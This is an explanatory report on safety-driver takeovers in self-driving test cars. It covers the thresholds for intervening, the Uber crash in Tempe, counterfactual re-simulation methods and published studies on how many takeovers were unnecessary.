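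Time pressure therefore pushed people in the simulator towards a simple rule, but that rule was not always to distrust the car. This seems to conflict with the safety drivers' claim that they rely on themselves in emergencies. One likely reason is that the simulator participants heard a recommendation, whereas safety drivers usually get none. Participants also had no crash to fear, because they answered by pressing a key and the trial then ended without showing the result. Safety drivers may also describe their split-second decisions inaccurately.

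### Predicting when a driver will take over

In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) tried to predict individual drivers' takeovers from their trust, perceived risk and mental workload. Sixteen people aged 19 to 31 each rode through a simulated city in a Level 3 car and could switch the automation on and off as they liked. Construction zones forced the car to merge into the left lane. At some junctions the simulation paused, and participants rated their trust, the risk of an accident and their workload from 0 to 100.

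The automation never made a mistake, but nobody told the participants this. Any takeover made because the car seemed about to cause a crash was therefore a false alarm. The model does not distinguish these takeovers from those made for other reasons, such as wanting to drive.

The model updates each rating once a second. For trust, the equation is

*T*(next) = *a* × *T*(now) + *b* × *d* + *c*

where *d* is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. The number *a* sets how strongly trust persists, *b* is the effect of the construction zone, and *c* allows for a steady drift over time. Perceived risk and workload have equations of the same form. The model predicts that the driver will use the automation if trust is above a personal threshold, perceived risk is below one, or workload is above one. It predicts manual driving only when none of these holds, so in the model a frightened driver who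 still trusts the car enough leaves it engaged.

For the nine participants whose ratings the model fitted well, construction zones on average lowered trust and raised perceived risk and workload. Perceived risk typically changed fastest and trust slowest. These experimental results come from a small group, but they support the idea that a difficult stretch of road can make people doubt a car that is working perfectly.

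The model's predictions were less convincing. When fitted to a whole drive, the model correctly predicted whether automation was on or off more than 80% of the time for 13 of the 16 participants. But drivers stay in one mode for long periods, so a model can score well without predicting any takeovers. For one participant, it predicted no change and was still right 90% of the time.

In a harder test, Jeevanandam and Jain fitted the model to the first half of a drive and used it to predict the second half. They did this for the seven participants whom the model had described best. It was right more than 80% of the time for four of them, including one whose three takeovers it predicted correctly. For the other three it was right 67%, 41% and 36% of the time, and the last two rates are below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

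## Is it a mistake to take over too often?

A safety driver can be right to take over even if most takeovers turn out to be unnecessary. Braking unnecessarily usually causes only a jolt, but failing to brake for a pedestrian can kill someone, so it makes sense to act on a small chance of a crash. That chance should be higher when the takeover itself could do more harm. How often the driver should act also depends on how often the system fails.

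### Hits, misses and the threshold for acting

Signal detection theory describes mathematically how people make yes-or-no decisions from uncertain evidence, such as deciding whether a faint tone is present in noise. For a safety driver, the "signal" is a car that is about to crash, and there are four possible outcomes.

| | The car would have crashed | The car would have coped |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver takes over** | Hit | False alarm |
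| **Driver leaves the system engaged** | Miss | Correct restraint |

Suppose every moment of a drive is scored by how alarming it looks to the driver. The scores for moments when the car would crash form one bell curve, and the scores for moments when it would cope form another, lower on the scale. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) defines sensitivity, written *d*′, as the distance between the centres of the two curves. The threshold, or criterion, is the level of alarm at which the driver takes over.

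The curves overlap because some safe moments look worse than some dangerous ones. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, point out that people in this position cannot reduce their misses without making more false alarms. A driver who lowers the threshold for taking over will miss fewer dangers but take over unnecessarily more often. To reduce both errors, the driver has to get better at telling safe moments from dangerous ones. That is sometimes impossible, as it was at first in the example of the stopped queue.

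Signal detection theory classifies what people do, whatever they believe. Its false alarms therefore include precautionary takeovers when the car would have coped.

### How small a chance of a crash is enough?

Let *p* be the chance that the car would crash if the driver did nothing, *L* the loss if it does, and *k* the expected harm of taking over. Leaving the system engaged has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Taking over costs *k*, assuming that it prevents the crash. The driver should therefore take over when

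*p* × *L* > *k*

or, equivalently, when *p* is greater than *k*/*L*. The rule also follows from the formula that Lynn and colleagues use for the expected value of a threshold, which weights the payoff of each of the four outcomes by its probability. Here the payoff is −*k* for any takeover, −*L* for a miss and zero for correct restraint.

Suppose a crash would do 1,000 units of harm, and an ordinary takeover, in which the driver brakes and stays in the lane, does 1 unit on average. The threshold for taking over is then a 0.001 chance of a crash. Of 1,000 takeovers at exactly that level of risk, about 999 would be unnecessary. At ten times that risk, about 99 in 100 would still be unnecessary. A high share of unnecessary takeovers therefore does not prove that a fleet's drivers have poor judgement.

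These numbers are only illustrative, and no driver can tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from a risk of 1 in 5,000. The rule is more useful to the people who write drivers' instructions than to a driver with a second to act. It also assumes that taking over always prevents the crash. If taking over prevented only half of the crashes, the threshold would double to 0.002.

Timing matters too. A driver who waits too long has to brake harder, and this increases *k* if someone is following closely.

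Steering into a lane without checking it increases *k* much more. Suppose there is a 1 in 50 chance that someone is there, and that hitting them would do 1,000 units of harm. This adds 20 units of expected harm to an ordinary takeover, so *k* becomes 21 and the threshold rises to 0.021, or about 1 in 48.

The driver should also compare the swerve with braking. If braking would prevent nine out of ten of the feared crashes, its expected harm is 1 + 0.1 × *p* × 1,000 units. The swerve's expected harm is 21 units, so it is better than braking only when *p* is above 0.2.

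When the feared crash is minor, a blind swerve may never be worthwhile. If a low-speed scrape between two cars would do 20 units of harm, *k* exceeds *L*, and the driver should not swerve even if the scrape is certain. The test driver in Mountain View may have faced a choice like this.

### One real danger in 10,000 tense moments

Suppose a safety driver faces 10,000 tense moments, such as the car braking late or another vehicle edging out of a side road, and the car would crash in only one of them. The driver takes over in 99% of dangerous moments and 1% of safe ones.

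On average, this driver makes 0.99 necessary takeovers and about 100 unnecessary ones (1% of 9,999 safe moments). Although the driver is right 99% of the time in both safe and dangerous moments, about 99% of the takeovers are unnecessary because there are so many more safe moments.

The driver still prevents most of the harm. With *L* at 1,000 and *k* at 1, the crash would cause 1,000 units of harm if nobody took over. About 101 takeovers cause 101 units, and the 1% chance of missing the danger adds 10, for a total of 111.

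A driver who took over in every tense moment would do far worse, losing 10,000 units. To justify a takeover in this example, the driver therefore needs some sign beyond tension that the moment is more dangerous than most.

### The fatal crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's log and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

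| Time before impact | What the software did | What the safety driver did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detected the pedestrian but classified her as a vehicle | Was already looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | Switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", without predicting that she would cross the car's path | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 s | Recognised an emergency but held back braking for one second | Looked up about 1 s before impact |
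| 0.2 s | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Was looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Disengaged | Began to steer left, at 39 mph |

The driver's phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react in time to prevent the crash. The risk would have been far above any sensible threshold for taking over, because she was walking across the road ahead and the car was not braking for her.

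But a lower threshold would not have helped this driver. Someone who is not watching the road has almost no sensitivity, and she had seen nothing that could make her doubt the car.

Uber's engineers had faced a similar choice between misses and false alarms. They designed the software to delay hard braking for a second because they worried it would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. They relied on the driver to act during that second, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms at its new top testing speed of 25 mph.

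Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

The driver had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB concluded that her long distraction was a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system too little because it rarely fails. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. A second person might have noticed the danger or reminded the driver to watch the road.

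In laboratory tasks, people who watch for rare signals also detect fewer of them as time passes. Skinner and Giesbrecht explain that people may become less sensitive to the signals, which increases false alarms, or may raise their threshold for responding, which reduces false alarms. When false alarms are already very rare, researchers cannot tell which has happened.

If a safety driver takes over less often towards the end of a shift, a company that counts only takeovers can't tell whether the driver has become more confident in the car or has stopped paying attention.

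### Drivers who saw the hazard and still crashed

Watching the road is not always enough. In three experiments on a Swedish test track, 106 Volvo Cars employees, none of them test drivers, supervised a car that followed another vehicle for about half an hour. The car drove almost faultlessly until the vehicle in front swerved, revealing a stationary balloon car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds ahead.

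In the first experiment, the car braked by itself, and only one of 30 participants started steering before it braked. In the other two experiments, the car did not brake, and 21 of 76 participants (28%) hit the object. Some of those who hit it were looking at it and had their hands on the wheel.

Sixty of the 76 participants had learned beforehand that the system could not detect objects on the road and that they would have to brake or steer, but 16 of these 60 still crashed. Keeping hands on the wheel did not seem to help. Nine of the 30 participants who had to do so crashed, compared with seven of the other 30.

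The participants who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others. They gave these ratings afterwards, so some may have been justifying their inaction. But several also said they had expected the car to handle the situation, which fits the high ratings. They could see the hazard but underestimated *p* because the car had driven so well until then.

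Telling drivers to act when in doubt would have helped only those who began to doubt the car in time. Of the 16 who crashed after the training, 11 said they realised too late that they needed to act.

The 28% figure should not be applied to safety drivers on public roads. The track had no other traffic, the obstacles were soft and a backup driver was in the car. Some participants thought hitting the object would probably not be dangerous, so for them *L* was small and waiting was less reckless than it looks.

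*The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) reports that a third of drivers crashed when nothing prompted them to act, whether or not they had to keep their hands on the wheel. That experiment used the same test set-up, so it is not independent confirmation. In another experiment, drivers did not have to supervise the car, and it issued a takeover request shortly before the hazard came into view. All of them took control and none crashed. The two experiments differed in several ways, but the results suggest that people can respond well once they know they have to, and that it is harder to decide, unprompted, that the car needs help.

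### "If in doubt, take over"

Unlike the manager in China who wanted prompt takeovers, Uber expected its drivers to intervene in an emergency only if a collision was imminent, not just because the software had made an error or misclassified an object. This high threshold was especially risky when the software was also suppressing braking.

"If in doubt, take over" is sound advice when the feared crash is serious and the takeover is likely to do little harm. If a pedestrian may be about to step into the road and nobody is close behind, the driver should brake. The advice also suits a new system that often makes dangerous mistakes.

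It is less suitable for steering. The NTSB describes a case in which an oncoming vehicle entered an Uber test car's lane, and the Uber driver took control, steered away and hit a parked car. That may well have been better than a head-on collision, but it would be a poor way to avoid a light bump. A safer instruction would be to brake in the lane when in doubt and steer only into space the driver has checked.

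Braking also carries some risk. Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode in the 18 months before Tempe, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind.

The best threshold on the driver's scale of alarm rises as the system improves and real dangers become rarer. The table below compares two drivers with the same sensitivity, a *d*′ of about 4.65. The cautious driver from the earlier example catches 99% of dangers and takes over in 1% of safe moments. The selective driver waits for stronger evidence, takes over in only 0.1% of safe moments, and catches about 94% of dangers if the two bell curves have the same width. The figures are units of harm per 100,000 tense moments, with *L* at 1,000 and *k* at 1.

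| Real dangers per 100,000 tense moments | Nobody takes over | Cautious driver | Selective driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 2,100 | 6,100 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1,110 | 700 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 160 |

With the least reliable system, the cautious driver does much better than the selective driver, but when there are ten dangers, the selective driver does better. When there is only one, the cautious driver's thousand or so needless takeovers do slightly more harm than the crash would have done. The selective driver still prevents most of the harm, so even this system benefits from supervision.

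A company has to estimate how common real dangers are, and their frequency can change quickly. Google's test cars in California drove 785 miles per disengagement that required immediate manual control in late 2014 and 5,318 miles a year later, according to Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars in California Handed Control to Human Drivers*. These figures are only a rough guide to the danger, because not every such disengagement would have ended in a crash. But if danger fell at a similar rate, a threshold for taking over that suited the cars at the start of the year would have been too low by the end.

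Raising the threshold for takeovers too early is more dangerous than raising it too late, because a software update can introduce new faults and a missed failure does far more harm than an unnecessary takeover. Companies should therefore base the change on evidence from the whole fleet. A driver who has seen no failures for months has little evidence about a danger that occurs once in 100,000 tense moments.

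The table also assumes that drivers stay equally alert as failures become rarer, which is optimistic. If boredom reduced the selective driver's *d*′ from 4.65 to 3, and the driver still took over in 0.1% of safe moments, the share of dangers caught would fall from 94% to about 46%. The harm in the last row would rise from 160 to about 640.

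## How do engineers work out what the car would have done?

Engineers restart the driving software in a simulator from the moment of the takeover and let it drive on. If the simulated car hits something, the takeover probably prevented a collision. If it stops or steers clear with room to spare, the takeover was probably unnecessary.

Working out what the car would have done is difficult because everything recorded after the takeover shows it under the safety driver's control. If the software had kept driving, the car would have been somewhere else, its sensors would have had a different view, and other road users might have behaved differently.

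### What the log and the driver record

In the earlier example, a test car approaches a stopped queue at 15 metres per second, and the software would start braking 37.5 metres before the point where the car should stop. This time the safety driver brakes with 41.25 metres left, a quarter of a second before the software would have acted. The driver brakes at 4 m/s².

To restart the drive from the moment of the takeover, engineers need the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration at that point, along with the sensor data. *A Counterfactual Safety Margin Perspective on the Scoring of Autonomous Vehicles' Riskiness* (Zanardi, Censi and colleagues, 2023) also requires a map of the road and the movements of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. The log should identify the software version too, because another version might brake at a different point.

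The car can flag the event because its computer detects the switch to manual driving. *Developing IncidentUIdroid* (Mehta, Chkhaidze and Wang, 2020), a student project at the chipmaker Nvidia, describes how this worked in Nvidia's test cars. The driving software logged the time of each switch and sent a survey to a screen in the car. The crew gave the cause, such as a safety issue or the end of the drive, and rated how uncomfortable the car's forward-and-back and sideways movements were. The software could not drive the car again until they submitted the survey.

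A takeover attributed to a cause such as "safety issue" could be either a false alarm or precautionary, so a company that wants to count false alarms also has to ask what the driver thought would happen.

Engineers next decide which events need closer study, a step called triage. Schwall and colleagues report that only a tiny fraction of Waymo's disengagements were for safety reasons. Waymo still analyses every disengagement, which can catch cases where a driver took over for an ordinary reason and happened to prevent a crash. *Using Re-Simulation to Verify an AV Stack Against Disengagements* (2021), an explainer from Applied Intuition, which sells simulation software, describes automatic pass-or-fail rules that help engineers pick out the real problems.

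### Why playing the log back is not enough

In open-loop replay, engineers feed the recorded sensor data to the software, but the car follows its original path whatever the software decides.

This is a good way to check what the software perceived. Engineers can compare its output with hand-labelled objects to see whether it detected the last vehicle in the queue and how accurately it located that vehicle. They can also look at what the software was planning when the driver took over. The takeover was probably justified if the software had never detected the queue, and is more likely to have been unnecessary if the software had already planned to brake.

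The plans the software makes after the takeover are much less informative, because the driver is already slowing the car. In the table below, "logged car" is the car as the driver stopped it, and "re-simulated car" is the same car as the software would have driven it. "Distance left" is the distance to the point where the car should stop, just short of the queue.

| Time after takeover | Logged car's speed | Logged car's distance left | Braking the logged car still needs | Re-simulated car's distance left |
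|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 15 m/s | 41.3 m | 2.7 m/s² | 41.3 m |
| 1 s | 11 m/s | 28.3 m | 2.1 m/s² | 27.1 m |
| 2 s | 7 m/s | 19.3 m | 1.3 m/s² | 15.8 m |
| 3 s | 3 m/s | 14.3 m | 0.3 m/s² | 7.6 m |
| Once stopped | 0 m/s | 13.1 m | none | 0 m |

This software starts braking only when stopping in time requires a deceleration of at least 3 m/s². In the replay, the required deceleration starts at 2.7 m/s² and falls, so the software never issues a braking command. A reviewer looking for one could wrongly conclude that the software had missed the queue. In the re-simulation, the software starts braking a quarter of a second after the point of the takeover, and the car stops in the right place.

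Researchers see a similar problem when they compare driving models. *LaWanle* (2026), a study of why such models struggle with turns, points out that open-loop and closed-loop tests rank them differently. The software's decisions move the car only in closed-loop tests.

### Restarting the software from the takeover

Schwall and colleagues describe how Waymo re-simulated takeovers in its Phoenix study. The steps were as follows.

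1. Give the simulated car the position, orientation, velocity and acceleration that the real car had just before the takeover.
2. Run the software version that was in the car at the time.
3. Feed it the recorded sensor data.
4. Let it drive for the next few seconds and calculate the car's new path.
5. Check whether that path overlaps at any moment with the recorded position of another road user.
6. If it does, replace that road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would try to avoid the collision.
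7. If the two still touch, estimate how severe the contact would be.

Waymo did not use its newest software in the second step, because engineers had improved that software by studying these same takeovers. Using it would have made the cars on the road in 2019 look better than they were. Waymo does run later versions on old takeovers to test whether a change to the software has solved a problem.

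The third step is hard because the sensors recorded the view from the path the driver took. Applied Intuition describes a common solution for software that has separate parts for perception and planning. The perception part turns the recorded data into a list of objects. The simulator then adjusts each object's position relative to the simulated car, and only the planning part reacts to the new situation. In the queue example, the logged car stops 13 metres further back than the re-simulated one. Without the adjustment, the planning software would overestimate the room ahead by up to 13 metres and might drive the simulated car into the queue.

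Companies can also re-simulate whole drives instead of only the seconds after a takeover. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) compares the two methods. Re-simulating whole drives lets engineers test new software on a huge number of miles already driven. Simulating only what follows a takeover is more credible, because the software was driving in real traffic until that point. This second method is the natural choice for judging a takeover.

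### When the car behind cannot react

The overlap check can find collisions that would not have happened. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that slows because it has detected a pedestrian on the pavement near a crossing. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over and returns to the original speed, so the driver behind has no reason to slow down. In the re-simulation, the software keeps slowing the car, but the following car still moves as it did in the log and hits it from behind.

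Suppose both cars are travelling at 10 m/s with a 15-metre gap between them, and the software would slow the front car at 2 m/s² until it reached 4 m/s. The naive replay keeps the car behind at 10 m/s, so it hits the front car after 4 seconds. But an ordinary driver might react 1.5 seconds after the front car starts to slow and brake at 3 m/s² until the speeds match, in which case the gap never falls below 9 metres.

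Waymo models how people avoid collisions by assuming that they react when events do not match their expectations, for example when the car ahead brakes unexpectedly. The simulated person responds after a delay by braking, swerving or both, within the limits of what people can do. Waymo based the models on recordings of real collisions and near-collisions. It uses different models for lorry drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, and for different events, such as a car braking ahead or someone emerging from behind an obstacle.

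Replayed traffic also distorts results in general tests of driving software. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested driving models in scenes reconstructed from real logs and found that replaying recorded traffic produced too many collisions overall but too few caused by the tested car. A company that relied on such replay could therefore credit its safety drivers with preventing crashes that were never likely and overlook some of its software's mistakes.

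If the car would still have collided after the other person had a chance to react, Waymo estimates the likelihood of injury based on what the car would have hit and the speed and angle of impact. A takeover that prevents a serious crash achieves much more than one that prevents a gentle bump, though both count as averted contacts.

### One reaction time or many

For the Phoenix study, Waymo gave each simulated person a single response, so each takeover had one outcome. This method is simple to explain, but it leaves out how much people vary. In the pedestrian example, a driver who reacts after 1.5 seconds stops well short of the car in front, while one who takes more than 3 seconds hits it. If 2% of drivers are that slow, 100 similar situations would lead to about two collisions, but a model with one typical driver would predict none.

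Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues (2025), in *Fractional Collisions*, present a way to count such risks. They work for Nuro, and their method is designed for conflicts between two road users. It first identifies who created the conflict and who has to respond, then finds the earliest moment at which the responder could have noticed the danger. From that moment, it simulates a range of reaction times and works out the result of each. The expected number of collisions of a given severity is

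*F*(*s*) = Σ *p*(*t*)

where *p*(*t*) is the probability of reaction time *t*, and the sum covers every reaction time that leads to a collision of severity *s*. The full method also varies how hard the responder brakes.

In the researchers' illustration, a cyclist rides past a stop line into the path of a car. Drivers who react fastest stop in time (50% probability), slower ones cause property damage (30%), and the slowest cause an injury (20%). The two collision probabilities add up to 0.5 "fractional collisions". A method that used only one reaction time would give either a collision or a miss, and a small change in that time could reverse the result.

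For crashes between vehicles, Nuro estimates severity from how much the impact changes each vehicle's velocity. A change of less than 6 mph counts as property damage, 6 to 20 mph as an injury, and more than 20 mph as a more serious injury. If the following driver in the pedestrian example never reacted, the cars would collide at a closing speed of 6 m/s. If they weighed the same and moved together after the impact, each car's speed would change by 3 m/s, or 6.7 mph, just enough to count as an injury.

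Re-simulating a takeover can show a misleading conflict. Roy-Singh and colleagues describe a test car that has right of way when its safety driver takes over and lets another car go first. In the re-simulation, the software keeps the test car going, but the other car still pulls out because it repeats what its driver did when the safety driver yielded. That driver appears to ignore the rules, but might have waited if the test car had not yielded.

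Nuro also used the method to test a software version on logs from 250,000 miles of driving. The software created six conflicts that carried some risk of a collision with another vehicle. In one, it began a right turn and then stopped for no good reason in front of approaching traffic, which carried an 8.5% chance of an injury. The probabilities for all six added up to 0.4 injury collisions and 1.7 property-damage collisions. Engineers can use these fractions to detect a risk that might not cause any crashes in 250,000 miles.

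The same logs produced 376 conflicts that other road users started. In all but 13, the software did at least as well as the modelled human drivers.

### Do fractional collisions match real ones?

The researchers tested the method on more than 300 scenes of collisions and near-collisions between road users. Most were reconstructed using data from SHRP2, a study in which volunteers drove cars fitted with recording equipment, or dashcam video from a company called Nexar. The table gives totals for the scenes they included in the final comparison.

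| Source | Actual collisions | Fractional collisions | Collisions if nobody reacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHRP2 | 17 | 17.15 | 34 |
| Nexar | 131 | 78.74 | 141 |

The SHRP2 total was within 1% of the real number, while assuming that nobody reacted doubled the total. The Nexar total was 40% too low. Some of that shortfall is expected, because most of the Nexar scenes were collisions, and the people in them may have reacted more slowly than average. A method that considers the whole range of drivers will give many of those scenes a good chance of ending safely.

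The close match for SHRP2 is weaker evidence than it seems, because it depends on how many near-collisions the researchers chose to include. The method gave 12.6 collisions for the 17 scenes in which people had crashed and 4.56 for the 65 in which they had not, which happens to total almost exactly 17. The researchers had chosen about four near-collisions for each collision, whereas the full database had about 15. If the other near-collisions carried a similar risk, using the database's ratio would have raised the total to about 30.

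The method also overestimated severity. It predicted 2.08 collisions in the most serious category, where none occurred, and 3.16 in the least serious, where seven occurred. The results support modelling people's reactions instead of replaying their movements, but they do not show that the probability for any single takeover is accurate to within 1%.

In another test, the researchers put Nuro's software in the responder's place in 205 reconstructed scenes. It had 26 collisions, compared with 103 for the people originally involved and 68.4 for the modelled drivers. The modelled drivers are the fairer comparison, since the researchers had chosen many of the scenes because someone had crashed.

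### How wrong could the other driver be?

Zanardi and colleagues ask how badly another road user would have to behave to cause a collision, which avoids having to choose a typical driver. They gradually make that behaviour worse, for example by delaying a driver's reactions or making the driver more likely to ignore a stop sign. The "counterfactual safety margin" is the smallest change that raises the probability of a collision above a chosen threshold. In the pedestrian example, a driver who would normally react in 1.5 seconds could react another 1.5 seconds late without the cars touching.

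A margin like this would help a reviewer compare two takeovers that both look unnecessary. If the cars would have crashed had the other driver reacted a tenth of a second later, safety depended on that driver's alertness, and the safety driver had a better reason to step in.

The researchers also show how outsiders can estimate the margin without access to the driving software. They simulate a car that does not react and one that reacts as well as possible, which gives the worst and best cases. An investigator could do the same for a takeover. In the queue example, a car that does nothing hits the queue and one that brakes well stops easily, so whether the takeover was necessary depends entirely on what the software would have done. In Mountain View, staying in the lane would probably have been enough to miss the motorcycle, so an outsider can check that part of Waymo's claim without its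 software.

### Learned estimates of the risk

Some companies may prefer to estimate the risk directly from patterns in past takeovers. The patent document *Safety Measurement for a Counterfactual Risk in Autonomous Vehicle Driving*, by Tien, Freeman and colleagues, describes a machine-learning model that does this. The model uses driving data from around the time of a takeover to project what would have happened if the driver had not taken over, then gives the probability of a collision.

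Such a score could help a large fleet decide which takeovers to examine first. But the model is difficult to train because nobody observes what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. Its training examples have to come from simulations, human reviewers or comparable situations in which nobody intervened. If they come from re-simulation, the model will learn any mistakes the simulator makes.

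A related type of model estimates the risk of a collision while the software is still driving. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes monitors that do this for a driving model. In simulated emergencies, the driving model crashed in 63.9% of runs. When one of the monitors could trigger the brakes, the rate fell to 23.7%.

This suggests that a learned monitor can detect many situations that the driving software handles badly. It does not show that the monitor could identify a safety driver's false alarms, since a monitor that braked too readily would also reduce collisions. To test whether it can, engineers would have to run it on takeovers and compare its scores with careful re-simulations.

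### Generating what the sensors would have seen

Adjusting a list of objects does not work for end-to-end software, which turns camera images and other sensor data directly into a driving plan. If the simulated car leaves the recorded path, this software needs images from the car's new position. Engineers can now generate them with neural sensor simulation, which uses machine learning to build a 3D scene from a drive log. UniSim, an early system from the self-driving company Waabi, turned a single log into a simulation with camera and lidar (laser-based distance) data.

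Engineers now use the technique routinely. Applied Intuition (2025) reported running thousands of neural simulations a day to test its own driving software. Published studies mostly use these simulations to test software in general, but engineers could also use them to simulate how an end-to-end system would have kept driving after a takeover.

The generated images become less reliable as the simulated car moves away from the recorded path. Li and colleagues therefore label each step of a simulation as trusted or untrusted. They measure how well the driving model detects objects when the simulated car is at different distances to the side of the path, and trust only the distances at which it detects them well enough. The car's heading must also be within 10 degrees of the recorded heading.

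In tests, one model had a detection score of 0.380 on real images. Its score fell to 0.265 on generated images from the recorded path and to 0.242 on generated images from three metres to the side. Most of the drop came from switching to generated images, so a simulated step that counts as trusted can still be harder for the software than the real road was.

This makes takeovers by braking easier to judge than takeovers by swerving. When the driver brakes, the car stays in its lane, and the simulated car follows nearly the same path. After a swerve like the one in Mountain View, the simulated car may be most of a lane's width from where the real car's cameras were.

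The way the simulator draws other vehicles can also affect whether a takeover appears necessary. In an experiment in *RECAST* (2026), the same driving model got different results when the surrounding vehicles were rendered differently. If the simulated car crashes without the takeover, engineers need to check whether it was reacting to a badly drawn vehicle.

World models give engineers more freedom to change the car's route, because they generate the scene from what they have learned about driving in general. Waymo (2026) uses its world model to test, for example, whether a car that yielded could safely have driven on. The company says the images stay realistic even when the simulated route differs so much from the recorded drive that reconstructed scenes stop looking real.

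Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* that a world model may generate a realistic future that is not the one that would have happened. These models usually receive the new action and the footage from before the car's action changes, but not the footage of what happened next. Suppose a safety driver brakes because another car might pull out of a side street, and the log shows that it did. Given only the earlier footage, a world model may generate a street where that car never appears. The takeover would then look unnecessary even if it had prevented a crash.

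The researchers confirmed the problem in a simulator, where they could run the same scene twice with different actions. Two world models often failed to reproduce events that should have stayed the same. The results improved considerably when they reused what the camera had actually recorded after the action changed, shifted it to the new viewpoint, and let the model fill in only what the camera had not seen.

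Their method assumes that other road users move as they did in the log, which is reasonable for about a second, before people have time to respond. But the re-simulated car in the queue example needs more than five seconds to stop, so engineers would still have to model how the driver behind reacts.

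## How many takeovers turn out to have been unnecessary?

No company or regulator appears to have published what share of takeovers made to prevent a crash were unnecessary. The closest result comes from a small field test by the Technical University of Munich, in which a reviewer judged 6 of 30 takeovers unnecessary.

Google and Waymo have published results from far more driving, but their percentages are not false-alarm rates, because the denominator is a different set of events.

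### Google's 69 takeovers

Between September 2014 and November 2015, Google's test cars drove themselves for 424,331 miles on public roads in California. Google reported 341 disengagements to the DMV for that period. In 272 of them, the system detected a fault and handed over control. In the other 69, the driver took over and Google judged the event relevant to safety. Google re-simulated those 69 and concluded that the takeover had prevented a contact in 13. In the other 56, the car very likely would not have touched anything even without the takeover.

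Google's drivers and software switched to manual driving many thousands of times in that period, mostly for routine reasons, and engineers used simulation to help pick out the events that mattered for safety. If the simulated car kept driving properly after a takeover, Google had no reason to include it in the 69. Most false alarms would therefore have been excluded before the count, so it would be wrong to conclude that 56 of the 69 takeovers (81%) were false alarms.

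The 56 takeovers had also exposed faulty driving. They count as unsafe driving without contact, so the driver had good reason to step in. All 69 takeovers may have been necessary.

The project became Waymo in December 2016 and used the same approach for its next report. Waymo (2016) told its drivers to take over if they had any doubt about safety, to make the ride more comfortable, or to keep traffic flowing. It did not say how many of these takeovers were false alarms.

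### Waymo's 27 simulated contacts in Phoenix

Waymo's 2019 data from Phoenix include many more takeovers. Safety drivers supervised 6.1 million miles of automated driving, and Schwall and colleagues counted every switch to manual driving, whatever the reason. In simulations of what would have happened without the takeover, the car touched nothing in more than 99.9% of cases and made contact with something in 27. Two real collisions would also have been worse without the takeover.

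Waymo did not publish the total number of disengagements, but the percentage sets a minimum. If 27 is less than 0.1% of the total, then the total is more than

27 / 0.001 = 27,000

Including the two real collisions raises the minimum to 29,000 switches to manual driving. Even with 27,000, the cars switched about once every 226 miles. Waymo's official rate for California in 2018 was one disengagement per 11,017 miles, almost fifty times lower. The places and years differ, but much of the gap probably comes from California's narrower definition of a disengagement.

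The 99.9% is not a false-alarm rate either, because many of these disengagements were not meant to prevent a crash. Schwall and colleagues do not say exactly how many were for safety reasons, and the false-alarm rate depends heavily on that number. Suppose there were 27,000 disengagements, and all 27 takeovers with simulated contact were for safety reasons. If 1% of all disengagements were for safety, 90% of those 270 takeovers averted no contact. If only 0.2% were for safety, half of those 54 takeovers averted no contact. In both cases, some of the takeovers without simulated contact would still have prevented unsafe driving, as Google's 56 did.

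An averted contact also doesn't prove that the software drove badly. In one simulation, a vehicle came the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane late at night. The software braked to a complete stop, but the other vehicle still hit the car at 29 mph.

The severity of the simulated contacts better shows what the safety drivers achieved. There were 29 contacts, including two real collisions counted by their simulated outcomes. Waymo expected no injury in 16 of them. The other 13 carried at least a 10% chance of a minor injury or worse, and five of those were severe enough to set off an airbag. Drivers therefore prevented a crash that could have injured someone, or made one less severe, about once every 470,000 miles.

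### Six unnecessary takeovers out of 30

Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026), in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, tested a converted Volkswagen van running Autoware, an open-source driving system. Over four days in September 2025, the van made 26 trips on a suburban route of up to 9.9 km that included city streets, rural roads and a stretch of motorway. It drove itself for 236 km with 30 disengagements, or one every 8 km. The safety driver started 25 of them, and a remote operator started the other five.

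An expert then reviewed the logs and put each disengagement into one of five classes:

- **Critical:** a collision or other serious hazard was imminent.
- **Precautionary:** the system misbehaved for a short time but would probably have recovered.
- **Regulatory:** the takeover prevented only a traffic offence.
- **Deadlock:** the car had stopped safely but could not work out how to continue.
- **False positive:** the car was driving safely and legally, and the driver intervened out of discomfort or caution.

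Six takeovers were false positives. In five of them, the car was approaching an object it had already detected. In the sixth, it was approaching the stop line at a traffic light. The researchers think the drivers probably doubted that the car had seen what was ahead, as in the example of the stopped queue.

Six out of 30 is 20%, but the 30 include events in which nobody had reason to fear a crash. Judging by the descriptions, eight were deadlocks, mostly behind parked vehicles, and three were traffic-light violations without immediate danger. Excluding those gives 6 out of 19, or 32%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 15% to 54%, because there are so few events.

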